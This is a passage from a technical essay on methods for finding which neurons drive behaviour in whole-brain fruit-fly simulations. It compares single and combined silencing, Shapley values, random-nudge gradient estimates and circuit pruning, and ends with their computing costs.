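Inhibition does show up when something else makes the network active. Shiu and colleagues drove the sugar-sensing neurons together with a group of taste neurons called Ir94e, whose activation was thought to attract flies. In the model, the Ir94e neurons reduced MN9's firing but couldn't stop it when the sugar signal was strong, whereas neurons that detect bitter tastes could. Experiments that gave flies weak and strong sugar solutions confirmed both predictions. A user can therefore look for inhibitory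 neurons by activating them during a stimulus, or by adding background firing to the whole network, as Minnick and colleagues did in their model of the brain and nerve cord.

In flies, activating the Usnea cells triggers feeding movements and silencing them weakens the response to sugar, but in the model neither manipulation has these effects. Shiu and colleagues guessed that Usnea acts through neuropeptides. In flies, they reduced the activity of a neuropeptide-processing gene in the Usnea cells alone and got the same effect as silencing the cells. Because the model leaves out neuropeptides, no perturbation of it could have revealed this mechanism, and adding background firing wouldn't have helped.

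### Errors in the model and errors in the method

The results for Phantom and Usnea accurately describe the simulation but are wrong about the fly, so correcting them requires changing the model rather than improving the attribution method.

The model's assumptions therefore matter as much as the perturbations. Shiu and colleagues changed several of them and repeated all 164 comparisons with experiments. When they raised or lowered the strength of every synapse by 30% and adjusted the sensory input to compensate, accuracy fell from 91% to 88% or 85%. Changing the balance between inhibition and excitation by 50% also made little difference. But the model assumes that the transmitter glutamate always inhibits, while in flies it can also excite. Making it excitatory eliminated the inhibitory effects of bitter and Ir94e neurons and raised the false alarm rate in the screen of 106 types from 1%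 to 16%.

Leaving out weak connections to save memory can change which neurons appear to explain a learned behaviour. In *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, Asis (2026) rebuilt the model with a rule that let it learn to associate an odour with punishment. When the model left out connections of fewer than five synapses, the learned change came entirely from neurons that promote approach. When it included them, neurons that promote avoidance also changed their firing, by 4.2 spikes a second instead of 0.1.

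Asis also provides a rare independent check of the original results. The rebuilt model, with weak connections missing and the signs of 44 neurons reversed, fully reproduced 8 of 13 benchmark results from Shiu and colleagues, partly reproduced 3 and failed on 2. The released model passed 4 of the 5 benchmarks Asis tried on it. The one failure was a dip in a motor neuron's firing about as large as the normal variation between seeds.

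Errors of the method are different, because further runs of the same simulation can reveal them. There are several ways to draw a wrong conclusion about the model from correct measurements:

- A cut-off can hide a real effect. One of the five neuron types that living flies need for their response to sugar fell short of the 20% threshold in the model, although silencing it had a significant effect. Reporting the size of each effect avoids this.
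- Eight chances to cross the threshold make it more likely that a neuron crosses it by luck. Repeating the borderline cases with new seeds would show which ones hold up.
- An artificial stimulus can exceed anything the neuron normally does. Driving the 106 cell types at 200 spikes a second instead of 50 produced five more false alarms. A neuron may be able to activate MN9 at a rate that it never reaches when the fly tastes sugar, in which case its sufficiency says little about the response to sugar.
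- Neurons that can stand in for one another may all look unnecessary. Something similar happens in living flies. According to *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*, activating any single neuron in the feeding circuit extends the proboscis, but silencing single neurons in its later stages didn't weaken the response.

Separating the two kinds of error helps the user decide where to spend effort. If a prediction fails in the fly and more runs with different settings don't change the prediction, the fault probably lies in the model (or in the fly experiment, since light doesn't always silence a neuron completely).

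### A microprocessor with every transistor tested

Even if the simulation were a perfect copy and the user could test every part of it, the user might still not understand how it works. Jonas and Kording argue this from such a case in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017).

In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording studied the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari games console. Other people had photographed the chip under a microscope and worked out the full wiring of its 3,510 transistors, which made possible a simulation accurate enough to run video games. Unlike a brain, the chip is deterministic, has only one type of transistor, and is completely understood by engineers. A good method should therefore produce the account an engineer would give, in which the chip fetches an instruction,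 decodes it, and sends numbers from its registers (small stores of data) to a unit that does arithmetic.

Jonas and Kording treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

| Games that no longer started | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three | 1,560 |
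| Two | 200 |
| One | 186 |
| None | 1,565 |

(The numbers add up to one more than the chip's 3,510 transistors.)

A neuroscientist who found 186 neurons that were each necessary for just one behaviour might conclude that each was specialised for that behaviour. Jonas and Kording call the equivalent conclusion, that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors, "grossly misleading". The transistors are parts of simple circuits, such as those that add two numbers, and one game happened to need a certain circuit during startup while the others didn't. There is no reason to expect the same pattern with a fourth game. Brown (2014) had made the same point in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, where an imaginary neuropsychologist studies computers damaged by hammer blows and learns that the video card is necessary for video. Jonas and Kording also tried several methods that only observe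 the chip's activity, and these didn't lead to an engineer's account of the chip either.

This is a serious objection to perturbing an emulation one neuron at a time, because Jonas and Kording had an emulation's main advantages, full access and exact repeatability. The list of 14 neurons necessary for MN9's firing could be misleading in the same way as the list of 186 transistors, since it doesn't show what any of the neurons computes.

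Some of the trouble came from the experiment's design. Jonas and Kording forced each transistor permanently on, which is closer to jamming a neuron in the firing state than to silencing it. They measured only whether a game started, which takes a huge number of operations. They acknowledge that the results would have meant more if the chip had been repeating a single operation, such as an addition. The sugar experiment comes closer to this, because it uses one taste and measures the firing rate of one motor neuron, which can fall by any amount.

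Tyler Benster makes a related criticism in NeuWrite West's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*. Computers tend to either run or crash, while disturbing a neuron is more likely to change behaviour slightly. Jonas and Kording also never tried stimulation. Benster argues that someone who varied the voltage on a single transistor and measured the result would quickly learn how a transistor works, and could then move on to small groups. That seems right for the smallest circuits, but describing the whole chip this way would be much harder.

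Another explanation is that testing parts one at a time was the mistake. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found that disabling several parts of a small game-playing network at once gave a different and more coherent ranking than disabling them individually. They add that even the better ranking shows how much each part contributes, not what it computes.

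Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, largely accept the objection. They argue that interventions test causes, but that understanding comes mainly from careful study of behaviour, because different circuits can produce the same behaviour. On this view, a user of the fly emulation should first work out what the fly's feeding decision involves, such as weighing sugar against bitterness, and then perturb neurons to find out which ones carry out each part.

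Brains may also have no description as tidy as an engineer's account of a chip. Lindsay's *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) warns that researchers who test their methods only on systems they already understand may end up with methods that find only the simple mechanisms they expect. An artificial neural network is a less familiar test case, but nobody knows the right answer for one in advance.

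None of these replies fully answers Jonas and Kording, but their objection isn't a reason to prefer gradients. A saliency map is also a list of scores for parts, and because almost no small change to the chip would affect whether Donkey Kong starts, the gradient would almost always be zero. Jonas and Kording showed that attribution by any method falls short of understanding. Perturbation is therefore no worse than gradient methods in this respect, and in a spiking simulation it at least measures an effect that actually occurs.

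Jonas and Kording suggest that better theories would have helped most, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have looked for one. Shiu and colleagues did something like this in a second circuit, which makes a fly groom its antennae. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same neuron, one with 103 synapses and the other with 78. The model predicted that the first group would activate it strongly and the second hardly at all, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The synapse counts alone don't explain the difference. In the wiring diagram, Shiu and colleagues found three neurons, probably inhibitory, that receive input from the second group and connect to the same neuron, so the second group might be cancelling its own excitation. When they silenced those three neurons in the model, the second group could activate the target. They had not yet tried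 this in a living fly.

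## Neurons that act jointly: combined perturbations and Shapley values

Shiu and colleagues had good reason to silence the grooming circuit's three inhibitory neurons together, because neurons that can substitute for one another may all look unnecessary when silenced one at a time.

In the earlier example, neurons A and B each send one spike to the same resting neuron. If each has 170 synapses onto that target, silencing either neuron alone changes nothing. If each has 100, silencing either one prevents the target's spike. A and B together account for one spike in both cases, but adding their single effects gives zero in the first case and two in the second.

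Silencing both neurons in the same run exposes the error. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, compare the damage D from silencing a pair with the damage from silencing each member:

$$\gamma_{AB} = D(\text{neither}) + D(\text{both}) - D(A) - D(B)$$

Here γ is +1 when either neuron alone is enough to cause the spike, −1 when the spike requires both, and 0 when the two effects add. Measuring γ for one pair takes four runs per seed, but the fly model's 127,400 neurons form about 8 billion pairs. Testing pairs also misses any neuron that two or more others can each replace.

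### Redundancy in the brain-and-nerve-cord model

Minnick and colleagues' 172,433-neuron model of the fly's brain and nerve cord has a clear case of redundancy on a larger scale. It occurs in the antennal lobe, where odour signals first enter the brain. Projection neurons carry the signals to the Kenyon cells of the olfactory memory centre, while local neurons connect cells within the lobe. In the model, 105 of the local neurons, of eleven types, are cholinergic, meaning they release acetylcholine and excite their targets. The team silenced these types singly and in groups by setting the strength of their output synapses to zero.

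| Silenced types | Kenyon cells active | Predicted from single effects |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | |
| lLN1_bc (34 cells) | 50% | |
| Any one of the other ten | 66–68% | |
| The three largest together | 25% | 46% |
| All eleven together | 3% | 40% |

Together, the eleven types account for 65 percentage points of Kenyon-cell activity. In the single tests, ten of them hardly matter, and the effects of all eleven add up to 28 points. Random variation can't explain the difference, because the share of active cells varied between seeds by only about 0.03 percentage points.

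The likely cause is a loop in which projection neurons and local neurons excite each other. Once an odour has started it, the loop keeps 67% of the Kenyon cells firing even after the input stops. If one type of local neuron stops firing, the others can keep the loop going. The loop is probably an error in the model, since in real flies these local neurons excite projection neurons partly through electrical synapses, which the model lacks.

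### Effects that change sign

A neuron's effect can also depend on what the rest of the network is doing. The two DNa02 neurons, one on each side, carry steering commands from the brain to the nerve cord. In a walking fly, each shortens the strides of the legs on its own side, which turns the fly that way. In the otherwise silent model, driving one does the opposite and raises the activity of the leg motor neurons on its side.

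Minnick and colleagues then gave every neuron random background input at 2 spikes a second, which revealed suppression that had not been visible in the silent network. Driving DNa02 now lowered leg motor activity on its own side, by 1.35 spikes a second for the left neuron and 1.29 for the right. Both decreases were just short of the threshold the team had set in advance, although activity fell in every seed. Driving the left DNa01, a second steering neuron, gave a clearer result, lowering activity on its own side by 1.91 spikes a second and raising it on the other by 0.82.

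Background firing can also weaken responses, however. At the same 2 spikes a second, the response of the feeding motor neuron MN9 to sugar fell to 0.35 spikes a second, too weak to pass the team's test. A user may need to run each perturbation with and without background input and report both results.

Combined perturbations can also locate a fault. When the team removed the 4,608 cells of the olfactory memory centre, the simulated fly still walked but reached none of three odour sources in any of 20 runs. Removing the same number of random neurons left it reaching 2.55 on average. The team then removed the memory centre again, but fixed the one number that the body's steering rule takes from it at about its normal value. The fly reached all three sources. Its failure therefore came from losing that output, not from damage elsewhere. (The steering rule itself is hand-written, so the experiment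 doesn't show that the wiring computes the turn.)

### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among its members. To apply it to neurons, *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments* treats each neuron as a player and defines v(S) as the system's performance when the neurons in the set S are intact and all the others are perturbed. Neuron i's score is its average contribution over every order in which one could restore the neurons:

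$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{R}\Big[v\big(P_i(R)\cup\{i\}\big) - v\big(P_i(R)\big)\Big]$$

R runs over all n! orderings of the n neurons, and P_i(R) is the set of neurons that come before i in that ordering. With only A and B there are two orderings:

| | 170 synapses each | 100 synapses each |
|---|---|---|
| A's contribution if restored first | 1 | 0 |
| A's contribution if restored second | 0 | 1 |
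| Shapley value of A | ½ | ½ |
| Shapley value of B | ½ | ½ |
| Interaction γ | +1 | −1 |

The scores now sum to one spike in both cases, as they should. The sum is always correct because the contributions in any one ordering add up to the change from all neurons silenced to all neurons intact. So Shapley values have the completeness property that integrated gradients lose at a spike threshold, and they need no derivatives.

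But the scores are the same in both cases, so they don't show whether a neuron has a backup or is indispensable. Likewise, in a group of 20 neurons, each scores 0.05 whether any one of them can trigger the output or all 20 are required. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring interactions as well.

Nobody can try all n! orderings of a brain, so users estimate the average from a sample:

1. Put the neurons in a random order.
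2. Silence them all, then restore them one at a time in that order, running the simulation after each step.
3. Credit each change in output to the neuron just restored.
4. Repeat with new random orders and average each neuron's credits.

The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of orders. Each of the 20 interchangeable neurons contributes 1 in a twentieth of the orders and 0 in the rest, so its estimated score has a standard error of 0.022 after 100 orders and 0.007 after 1,000. *A general framework for characterizing optimal communication in brain networks* used 1,000 orders to score brain regions and found that the results correlated perfectly with those from 10,000.

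The number of orders needed for a given accuracy doesn't depend on the size of the network, but each order takes one run per neuron. For the fly model, 1,000 orders would take about 127 million runs. Scoring cell types instead of single neurons would take far fewer.

Many of those runs would also be uninformative. In the body simulations by Minnick and colleagues, the fly reached 2.5 of 3 odour sources after a random 20% of its neurons were removed, but only 0.3 after 50% were removed. Removing 70% left its leg motor neurons almost silent. Most of the steps in the first half of a random ordering would therefore compare one nearly immobile fly with another. It isn't safe to save time by skipping neurons that are silent in the intact run, because they may start firing once neurons that inhibit them are gone.

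### A neuron that matters only when others are missing

Fakhar and Hilgetag compared Shapley values with single lesions in a network of 19 artificial neurons that an evolutionary algorithm had developed to play Space Invaders. The network scored 337 points on average, compared with 148 for random play.

In the single-lesion tests, silencing neuron 0 along with all 11 of its connections hardly changed the score, but cutting only its connection to itself lowered the score more than any other single cut. Neuron 0 is the output for "do nothing". One of the inputs, which the paper labels −4, excites it, and its connection to itself inhibits it. Without that inhibition, neuron 0 takes over and the player stands still. Silencing the whole neuron avoids this because it also removes the "do nothing" output. After the self-connection was cut, also cutting the connection from input −4 restored the score.

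Shapley values estimated from 1,000 random orders ranked neuron 0 as the most important and gave input −4 a negative score. Silencing one element at a time had missed both results and instead marked two other neurons as harmful. Fakhar and Hilgetag then measured interactions between all pairs of connections, averaged over the state of the rest of the network, with 100 orders per element. The two connections onto neuron 0 had by far the strongest interaction, which is how they found the mechanism.

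This is a good argument for combined lesions but a weaker one for trusting the ranking. It is odd to call neuron 0 the network's most important part when the network plays about as well without it. Neuron 0 ranks first because the Shapley value averages its effect over many damaged versions of the network. The interactions between neurons may be more informative than the scores about what the intact network relies on.

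### Nudging every neuron at once

Silencing tests large changes. To get the effect of small ones, without backpropagation, the user can add a little drive to a neuron and measure how the output changes. Let f be the average output over many seeds, u the list of extra drives to all n neurons, and ε the size of the nudge. The finite-difference estimate for neuron i nudges it up in one run and down in another:

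$$g_i \approx \frac{f(u+\epsilon e_i)-f(u-\epsilon e_i)}{2\epsilon}$$

where e_i is a list with 1 for neuron i and 0 for the others. This takes a pair of runs for every neuron. Simultaneous perturbation nudges all the neurons in every run, each up or down at random, and averages over K pairs:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(u+\epsilon z_k)-f(u-\epsilon z_k)}{2\epsilon}\;z_{k,i}$$

Each z_k is a list of random signs, +1 or −1. If neuron i drives the output, the output will tend to be higher in runs where that neuron was nudged upwards. One set of runs therefore gives a score for every neuron. Evolution strategies use essentially the same formula, but draw the entries of z_k from a normal distribution, so some neurons get bigger nudges than others.

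The catch is that the other neurons' nudges also move the output. Their influence averages out to zero, but slowly. If the output responds linearly, the standard error of neuron i's score under random signs is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j\neq i} g_j^2}$$

If all 127,400 neurons of the fly model had equally large slopes, estimating each slope to within 10% would take about 12.7 million pairs of runs, a hundred times as many as finite differences would require with noise-free output. If only 100 neurons have a nonzero slope, 10,000 pairs are enough, compared with 127,400 for finite differences. The largest spurious score among the irrelevant neurons would be a little under half the true slope of the relevant ones, so the two groups should be easy to separate. The second case is probably closer to the truth, since few of the fly model's neurons are active in the sugar experiment.

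Nudging all the neurons together also helps when the simulation is noisy, because each run then provides information about every neuron. But nudging 127,400 neurons disturbs the network much more than nudging one, and shrinking the nudges to compensate makes their effects harder to distinguish from the noise.

The random-nudge estimate suits spiking networks mainly because it doesn't need a smooth output. With normally distributed nudges, it converges to the gradient of the network's average output when every neuron's drive jitters by ε. For example, a neuron 1 mV below threshold, given nudges with a standard deviation of 1 mV, fires in 16% of runs, and its chance of firing rises at a rate of 0.24 per millivolt. Unlike a surrogate gradient, the method estimates the true gradient of a system one can simulate, so with enough runs its signs are right for that system. The size of the nudges still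 matters, much as the steepness of a surrogate does, because larger nudges give more credit to neurons far below threshold.

### The wiring as a prior

Pospisil and colleagues proposed using the same kind of random stimulation to estimate the effectome, a map of how strongly each fly neuron affects the others. In a living fly, the experimenter would drive some neurons with randomly flickering light and record many others. Hidden inputs can make two neurons fire together when neither affects the other, so ordinary regression would show a false connection. Because the flicker is independent of those inputs, the method can estimate the connection by dividing the light's effect on the downstream neuron by its effect on the stimulated one.

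Even so, a brain has far too many pairs of neurons to estimate from a realistic amount of data. But only about 0.01% of the pairs in the fly brain have a synapse between them, and most of the error comes from assigning small effects to pairs that have none. The team therefore gave each effect w a prior, a starting guess that the data can override:

$$w_{ij} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(c\,n_{ij},\;\; |c\,n_{ij}| + \kappa\big)$$

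The first term is the expected effect, which is proportional to the number of synapses n and negative if they are inhibitory. The second is the variance. For unconnected pairs, the variance is the small constant κ, so only strong evidence moves the estimate away from zero.

In a linear simulation of 121,327 neurons, with one neuron stimulated and all the others recorded, the prior reduced the squared error at least tenfold. With the most data tested, the estimate with the prior explained most of the variance in the true effects, while the estimate without it explained none. This test favoured the method because the true effects were a noisy copy of the wiring diagram that supplied the prior. In a more realistic simulation with spikes, the estimates converged to the table of derivatives (the Jacobian) at the neurons' voltages at the time.

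Part of this advantage disappears in an emulation, because the user already knows the strength of every direct connection and there are no hidden inputs. But the user doesn't know how a small perturbation spreads through many neurons to the output in the network's current state. Knowing the wiring helps less with this, because short routes connect almost any two neurons in the fly brain.

The wiring may be more useful for choosing which neurons to perturb together. Pospisil and colleagues looked for the patterns of activity that last longest in a linear model of the brain. The top ten involved only about 50 neurons each, on average, and these groups were largely independent. If spiking simulations have similar groups, a user could test combinations within each group and ignore most other combinations. But the linear model can mislead here, because the four leading neurons of its top group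 only inhibit one another, so in a spiking model that starts out silent they would have nothing to suppress.

### Pruning down to a walking circuit

A user can also look for a small set of neurons that is enough to produce the output, instead of scoring all of them. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, did this for the rhythm that moves a fly's legs. Biologists had long assumed such circuits exist, but The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies* reports that nobody had identified the one for walking in any animal.

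The model covers 4,604 neurons that control the front legs. It uses smooth firing rates instead of spikes, and draws each neuron's unmeasured properties at random for every replicate. Stimulating DNg100, a neuron that makes even headless flies walk, produces rhythmic activity in the leg motor neurons.

1. Silence one interneuron (a neuron that is neither the stimulated one nor a motor neuron), choosing at random but favouring the less active ones.
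2. If the rhythm survives, delete the neuron for good. If it stops, put the neuron back.
3. Continue until no remaining interneuron can go without stopping the rhythm.

Of 1,024 searches, 636 ended with the same three neurons. DNg100 excites the first, E1, which excites the second, E2. E2 excites an inhibitory neuron, I1, which after a delay shuts off both E1 and E2. I1 then loses its input and falls silent, and the cycle starts again. The circuit also produced a rhythm when the team rebuilt it from leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

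Silencing neurons one at a time would have found E1 and E2 but missed the inhibition that the rhythm also depends on. In the full network, silencing E1 or E2 stopped the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons took over. In a wiring diagram from a second fly, most searches kept E1 and E2 but ended with a different inhibitory neuron.

Mahdavi and colleagues retested the circuit with 32 new draws of the neurons' properties. When the network was pruned to the stimulated neuron, the motor neurons and the three interneurons, the rhythm survived in all 32. Removing any one of the three interneurons from the pruned network stopped the rhythm in every draw. I1 is therefore necessary in the pruned network, even though the full network can produce the rhythm without it.

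Repeated pruning can also distinguish the two cases that have the same Shapley values, because they differ in how often the searches keep each neuron. If either A or B is enough and the order of deletion is random, half the searches will keep A and the other half B. If the output requires both, every search will keep both.

Deleting neurons one at a time takes thousands of runs. Mahdavi and colleagues avoid most of these runs by silencing a large batch together. If the rhythm persists, they remove the whole batch. If not, they split it and test the parts. In five of seven attempts, this reduced the 4,459 candidate interneurons to three after testing only 66 to 97 sets of neurons, and in three of those five, the remaining neurons matched the published three. Redundancy is the main obstacle, because two batches may each be removable alone but not together. The method therefore has to recheck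 every combined removal. In artificial test systems, combined removals failed this check 73% of the time when two neurons could replace each other, and never when effects simply added.

A pruned circuit explains only the output that the search preserved. Stimulating DNg100 more strongly speeds up the rhythm in the full model, and Pugliese and colleagues confirmed in flies that it also makes the legs step faster. The three-neuron circuit keeps the rhythm but loses this control of speed. Small circuits may also be harder to find in larger models. In a simulation of a whole male brain and nerve cord, the search by Mahdavi and colleagues kept 93 neurons besides the sensory and motor ones, and the output still lost 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1.

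### When scores do no better than guessing

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that, for some common questions, completeness does not guarantee that scores are meaningful. Their theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP's estimates of Shapley values. A method is linear in this sense if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input gets the score that its own function would give it.

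An input's score may not show how the output responds to a small change in that input, for example whether the output rises or falls when the input increases. With a single input whose baseline is 0 and actual value is 2, two functions can both go from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The first climbs steadily and is still rising at 2. The second climbs to 1.5 at an input of 1.5, then turns and is falling at 2. Completeness forces the score to be 1 for both, even though a slightly larger input would raise the first output and lower the second. Linearity extends the argument to any number of inputs, because adding separate functions of the other inputs does not change this input's score.

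The theorem states this in terms of a test that uses the score to decide between two possible behaviours near the actual input. Its sensitivity is the rate at which it detects the second behaviour when that is the true one, and its specificity is the rate at which it correctly sticks with the first. Both are worst cases over all the models under consideration. Then

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

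which is no better than tossing a coin. The result requires a baseline outside the region in question and a class of models flexible enough to bend between the two, as ordinary neural networks are.

A worst case may be rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on eight standard datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all tests. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

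The theorem is less informative about silencing neurons, because it concerns inputs that can vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values, and a neuron is either silenced or intact. But the two-neuron example shows a similar failure without the theorem. We can't tell from a Shapley value of ½ whether silencing A would abolish the spike or change nothing, and a single extra run would show which.

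*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves another negative result, that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof relies on the existence of several equally good models that give different rankings. An emulation is a single fixed model, so the result matters mainly for proxies.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that two simple approaches work. For small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to an input. For larger changes, the user can vary the inputs and run the model many times. In their example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so this method is practical only for small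 groups of neurons. The guarantee also holds only if there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. The spike count of a single run has no such limit, though an average over many seeds may.

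## Computing cost of each method, and using one to guide another

This section compares how much computation each method needs to score every neuron in an emulation for its effect on one output, such as a motor neuron's firing, over one simulated second. The unit is the plain run, which is one unchanged simulation of that second.

### How long a plain run takes

*Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* gives timings for the fly model of Shiu and colleagues on an ordinary computer running Brian2 and on 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. The table shows seconds of computing per simulated second.

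| Activity | Brian2 | Loihi 2, 0.1 ms steps | Loihi 2, 1 ms steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar experiment (average of 0.1 spikes a second) | 4.4 | 0.054 | 0.012 |
| Every neuron at 2 spikes a second | 10.2 | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| Every neuron at 40 spikes a second | 14.0 | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The chips are about 80 times faster than Brian2 in the sugar experiment at the same step size, but only 2.4 times faster when every neuron fires at 40 spikes a second. Much of their work is delivering spikes, so their speed advantage is largest when the network produces few of them.

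The chips also run a slightly different model. Each connection strength has to fit into nine bits, which capped the 1,091 strongest connections at about 255 synapses. A capped excitatory connection can still make a resting neuron fire on its own, since that takes only 162 synapses. However, some neurons fired a little more on the chips than in Brian2. A user could search for important neurons on the chips and then repeat the decisive runs in Brian2.

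### The memory that backpropagation needs

With EventProp, the backward sweep takes about as much computing as the forward run, and in the simulator Jaxley a gradient took about seven times as long as a simulation. Scoring every neuron by backpropagation therefore takes roughly as much computing as two to seven plain runs, however many neurons there are.

The difficulty is memory. The backward sweep needs the state of the network at every step, so, as *Comprehensive Online Training and Deployment for Spiking Neural Networks* (2024) points out, memory grows in proportion to the number of steps. The fly model has two variables per neuron, v and g. At 4 bytes each, with 10,000 steps in a simulated second, the history takes

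$$127{,}400 \times 2 \times 4 \times 10{,}000 \approx 10\ \text{gigabytes}$$

Many graphics processors have enough memory for that. The same calculation for a human brain's 86 billion neurons gives 6.9 petabytes, or 6.9 million gigabytes. Neither figure includes the synapses.

Exact gradients of spike times need much less memory. Landsmeer and colleagues explain that a surrogate slope is nonzero most of the time, which turns a sparse set of spikes into a dense signal, while an event-based gradient needs information only about the spikes. The sugar experiment produces about 13,000 spikes in a simulated second. Storing the neuron, time and synaptic current for each spike takes 12 bytes, or about 0.15 megabytes in total. A human brain averaging one spike per neuron per second would need about a terabyte for each simulated second. But exact gradients can't register spikes that appear or vanish.

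Checkpointing reduces the memory for any kind of backpropagation by recomputing most of the history:

1. During the forward run, save the network's state only once every 100 steps. This gives 100 saved states, called checkpoints.
2. Start the backward sweep with the last stretch of 100 steps. Rerun the simulation from the checkpoint at its beginning, and this time store every step.
3. Sweep back through the stretch, discard its steps, and move to the stretch before it.

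The computer holds at most about 200 states at once, instead of 10,000, so memory falls 50-fold, to 0.2 gigabytes for the fly and 138 terabytes for the human brain. This requires one extra forward run. Adding a second level of checkpoints inside each stretch cuts the number of states to about 65, which is 45 terabytes for the human brain, but requires two extra forward runs. The reruns must reproduce the original spikes, so each checkpoint must also include the spikes still in transit and the state of the random number generator.

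The Loihi 2 paper estimates that storing the connection strengths of a human brain would take about a petabyte, at one byte for each of 10¹⁵ synapses. With checkpointing, the history therefore takes less space than the connection strengths, which any simulation has to store anyway.

Recomputing values instead of storing them also suits hardware trends. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) says that processors' arithmetic speed has improved 3-fold every two years, while the speed at which they read and write memory has improved only 1.6-fold. If both trends continued for ten years, arithmetic would become 243 times faster and memory access about 10 times faster.

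### Gradients without a stored history

A program can also compute gradients while the simulation runs. For each connection, it keeps a running record, called an eligibility trace, of how a slightly different strength would have changed the network's current state. At each step it updates the traces, multiplies them by the current state's effect on the output, and adds the results to the gradient. *A Truly Sparse and General Implementation of Gradient-Based Synaptic Plasticity* (2025) contrasts this forward method with backpropagation, which needs more memory the longer the simulation runs.

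A change in one connection can eventually affect every neuron, so the exact method needs a trace for every pairing of a connection with a neuron. *Online learning of long-range dependencies* (2023) reports that memory grows as the cube of the number of neurons and computation as the fourth power. The fly needs less than this because most pairs of its neurons aren't connected. Even so, its 15 million connections and 127,400 neurons would need 1.9 trillion traces, or 7.6 terabytes at 4 bytes each. That is more than 700 times the memory backpropagation needs to store a whole simulated second.

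BrainTrace, a software package for training spiking networks, offers two ways to reduce the number of traces. The first keeps one trace per connection, which would take 60 megabytes for the fly. A single trace per connection can't follow a change that spreads to other neurons and returns later, although the documentation calls the resulting gradients exact. The second keeps one set of numbers for the sending neurons and another for the receiving neurons, and combines them to approximate each connection's trace. For the fly that is 254,800 numbers, or about 1 megabyte, however long the run lasts. The developers have used BrainTrace to fit a spiking network on the scale of the whole fly brain. The fitted network reproduced activity at the level of brain regions, but that doesn't show that BrainTrace's gradients for individual neurons are accurate.

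The smaller version also needs a setting for how fast the traces fade. The setting suggested in the documentation keeps 99% of a trace at each step, which leaves about a third after 100 steps. The documentation's example uses steps of 1 millisecond, so 100 steps last 100 milliseconds. The fly model uses steps of 0.1 milliseconds, so they last only 10 milliseconds, half the time constant of the model's voltage. Anyone applying the method to the fly model would have to make the traces fade more slowly.

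BrainTrace gives gradients for connection strengths, not for inputs or for neurons' activity. That is still enough to estimate the effect of silencing, because silencing neuron i in the fly model means setting all its outgoing strengths to zero. If w_ji is the strength of its connection to neuron j, the estimate is

$$\Delta_i \approx -\sum_j w_{ji}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial w_{ji}}$$

This is attribution patching applied to connections, and it inherits the same problem with large changes.

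It is unclear how much accuracy the approximations lose. *Estimating Post-Synaptic Effects for Online Training of Feed-Forward SNNs* (2023) compares different gradients for training networks to recognise spoken digits. Full backpropagation gave 78.1% accuracy, and two kinds of approximate forward gradients gave 75.2% and 70.5%. Training works even with rough gradients, so the lower accuracy suggests that the errors are large enough to matter for attribution.

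### Counting the runs for perturbation

Silencing each neuron in turn takes 127,400 runs for the fly. Most of these runs are unnecessary, because silencing a neuron that never fires changes nothing. In the sugar experiment, at most 455 neurons fired.

The table gives the time each method would take on a single system at the speeds measured for the sugar experiment, with one seed and 0.1-millisecond steps. It leaves out the time needed to change the network between runs.

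| Method | Plain runs | Brian2 | Loihi 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence each neuron that fires | 455 | 34 minutes | 24 seconds |
| Nudge all neurons at random (if 100 matter) | 20,000 | 25 hours | 18 minutes |
| Silence every neuron | 127,400 | 6.5 days | 1.9 hours |
| Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | 127 million | 18 years | 79 days |
| Silence every pair | 8.1 billion | 1,100 years | 14 years |

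A gradient would take between 9 and 31 seconds on a differentiable simulator as fast as Brian2, about half an hour less than silencing the neurons that fire. For the sugar experiment, that saving does not justify accepting an estimate instead of a measurement.

Gradients become more attractive when the user can't skip silent neurons. A search for sufficient neurons has to include every silent one, because activating it can have an effect. Silencing several neurons together can make silent ones start firing. If the user adds background firing to reveal inhibition, nearly every neuron is active and needs its own run.

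Perturbation runs don't depend on one another, a practical advantage the table doesn't show. A thousand ordinary processors could therefore silence each fly neuron individually in about ten minutes.

### Repeating runs to overcome noise

A single seed is rarely enough. Suppose that silencing a neuron changes the output by d standard deviations, where the standard deviation is the normal variation between seeds. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none, the number of runs needed with the neuron intact, and again with it silenced, is

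$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{16}{d^2}$$

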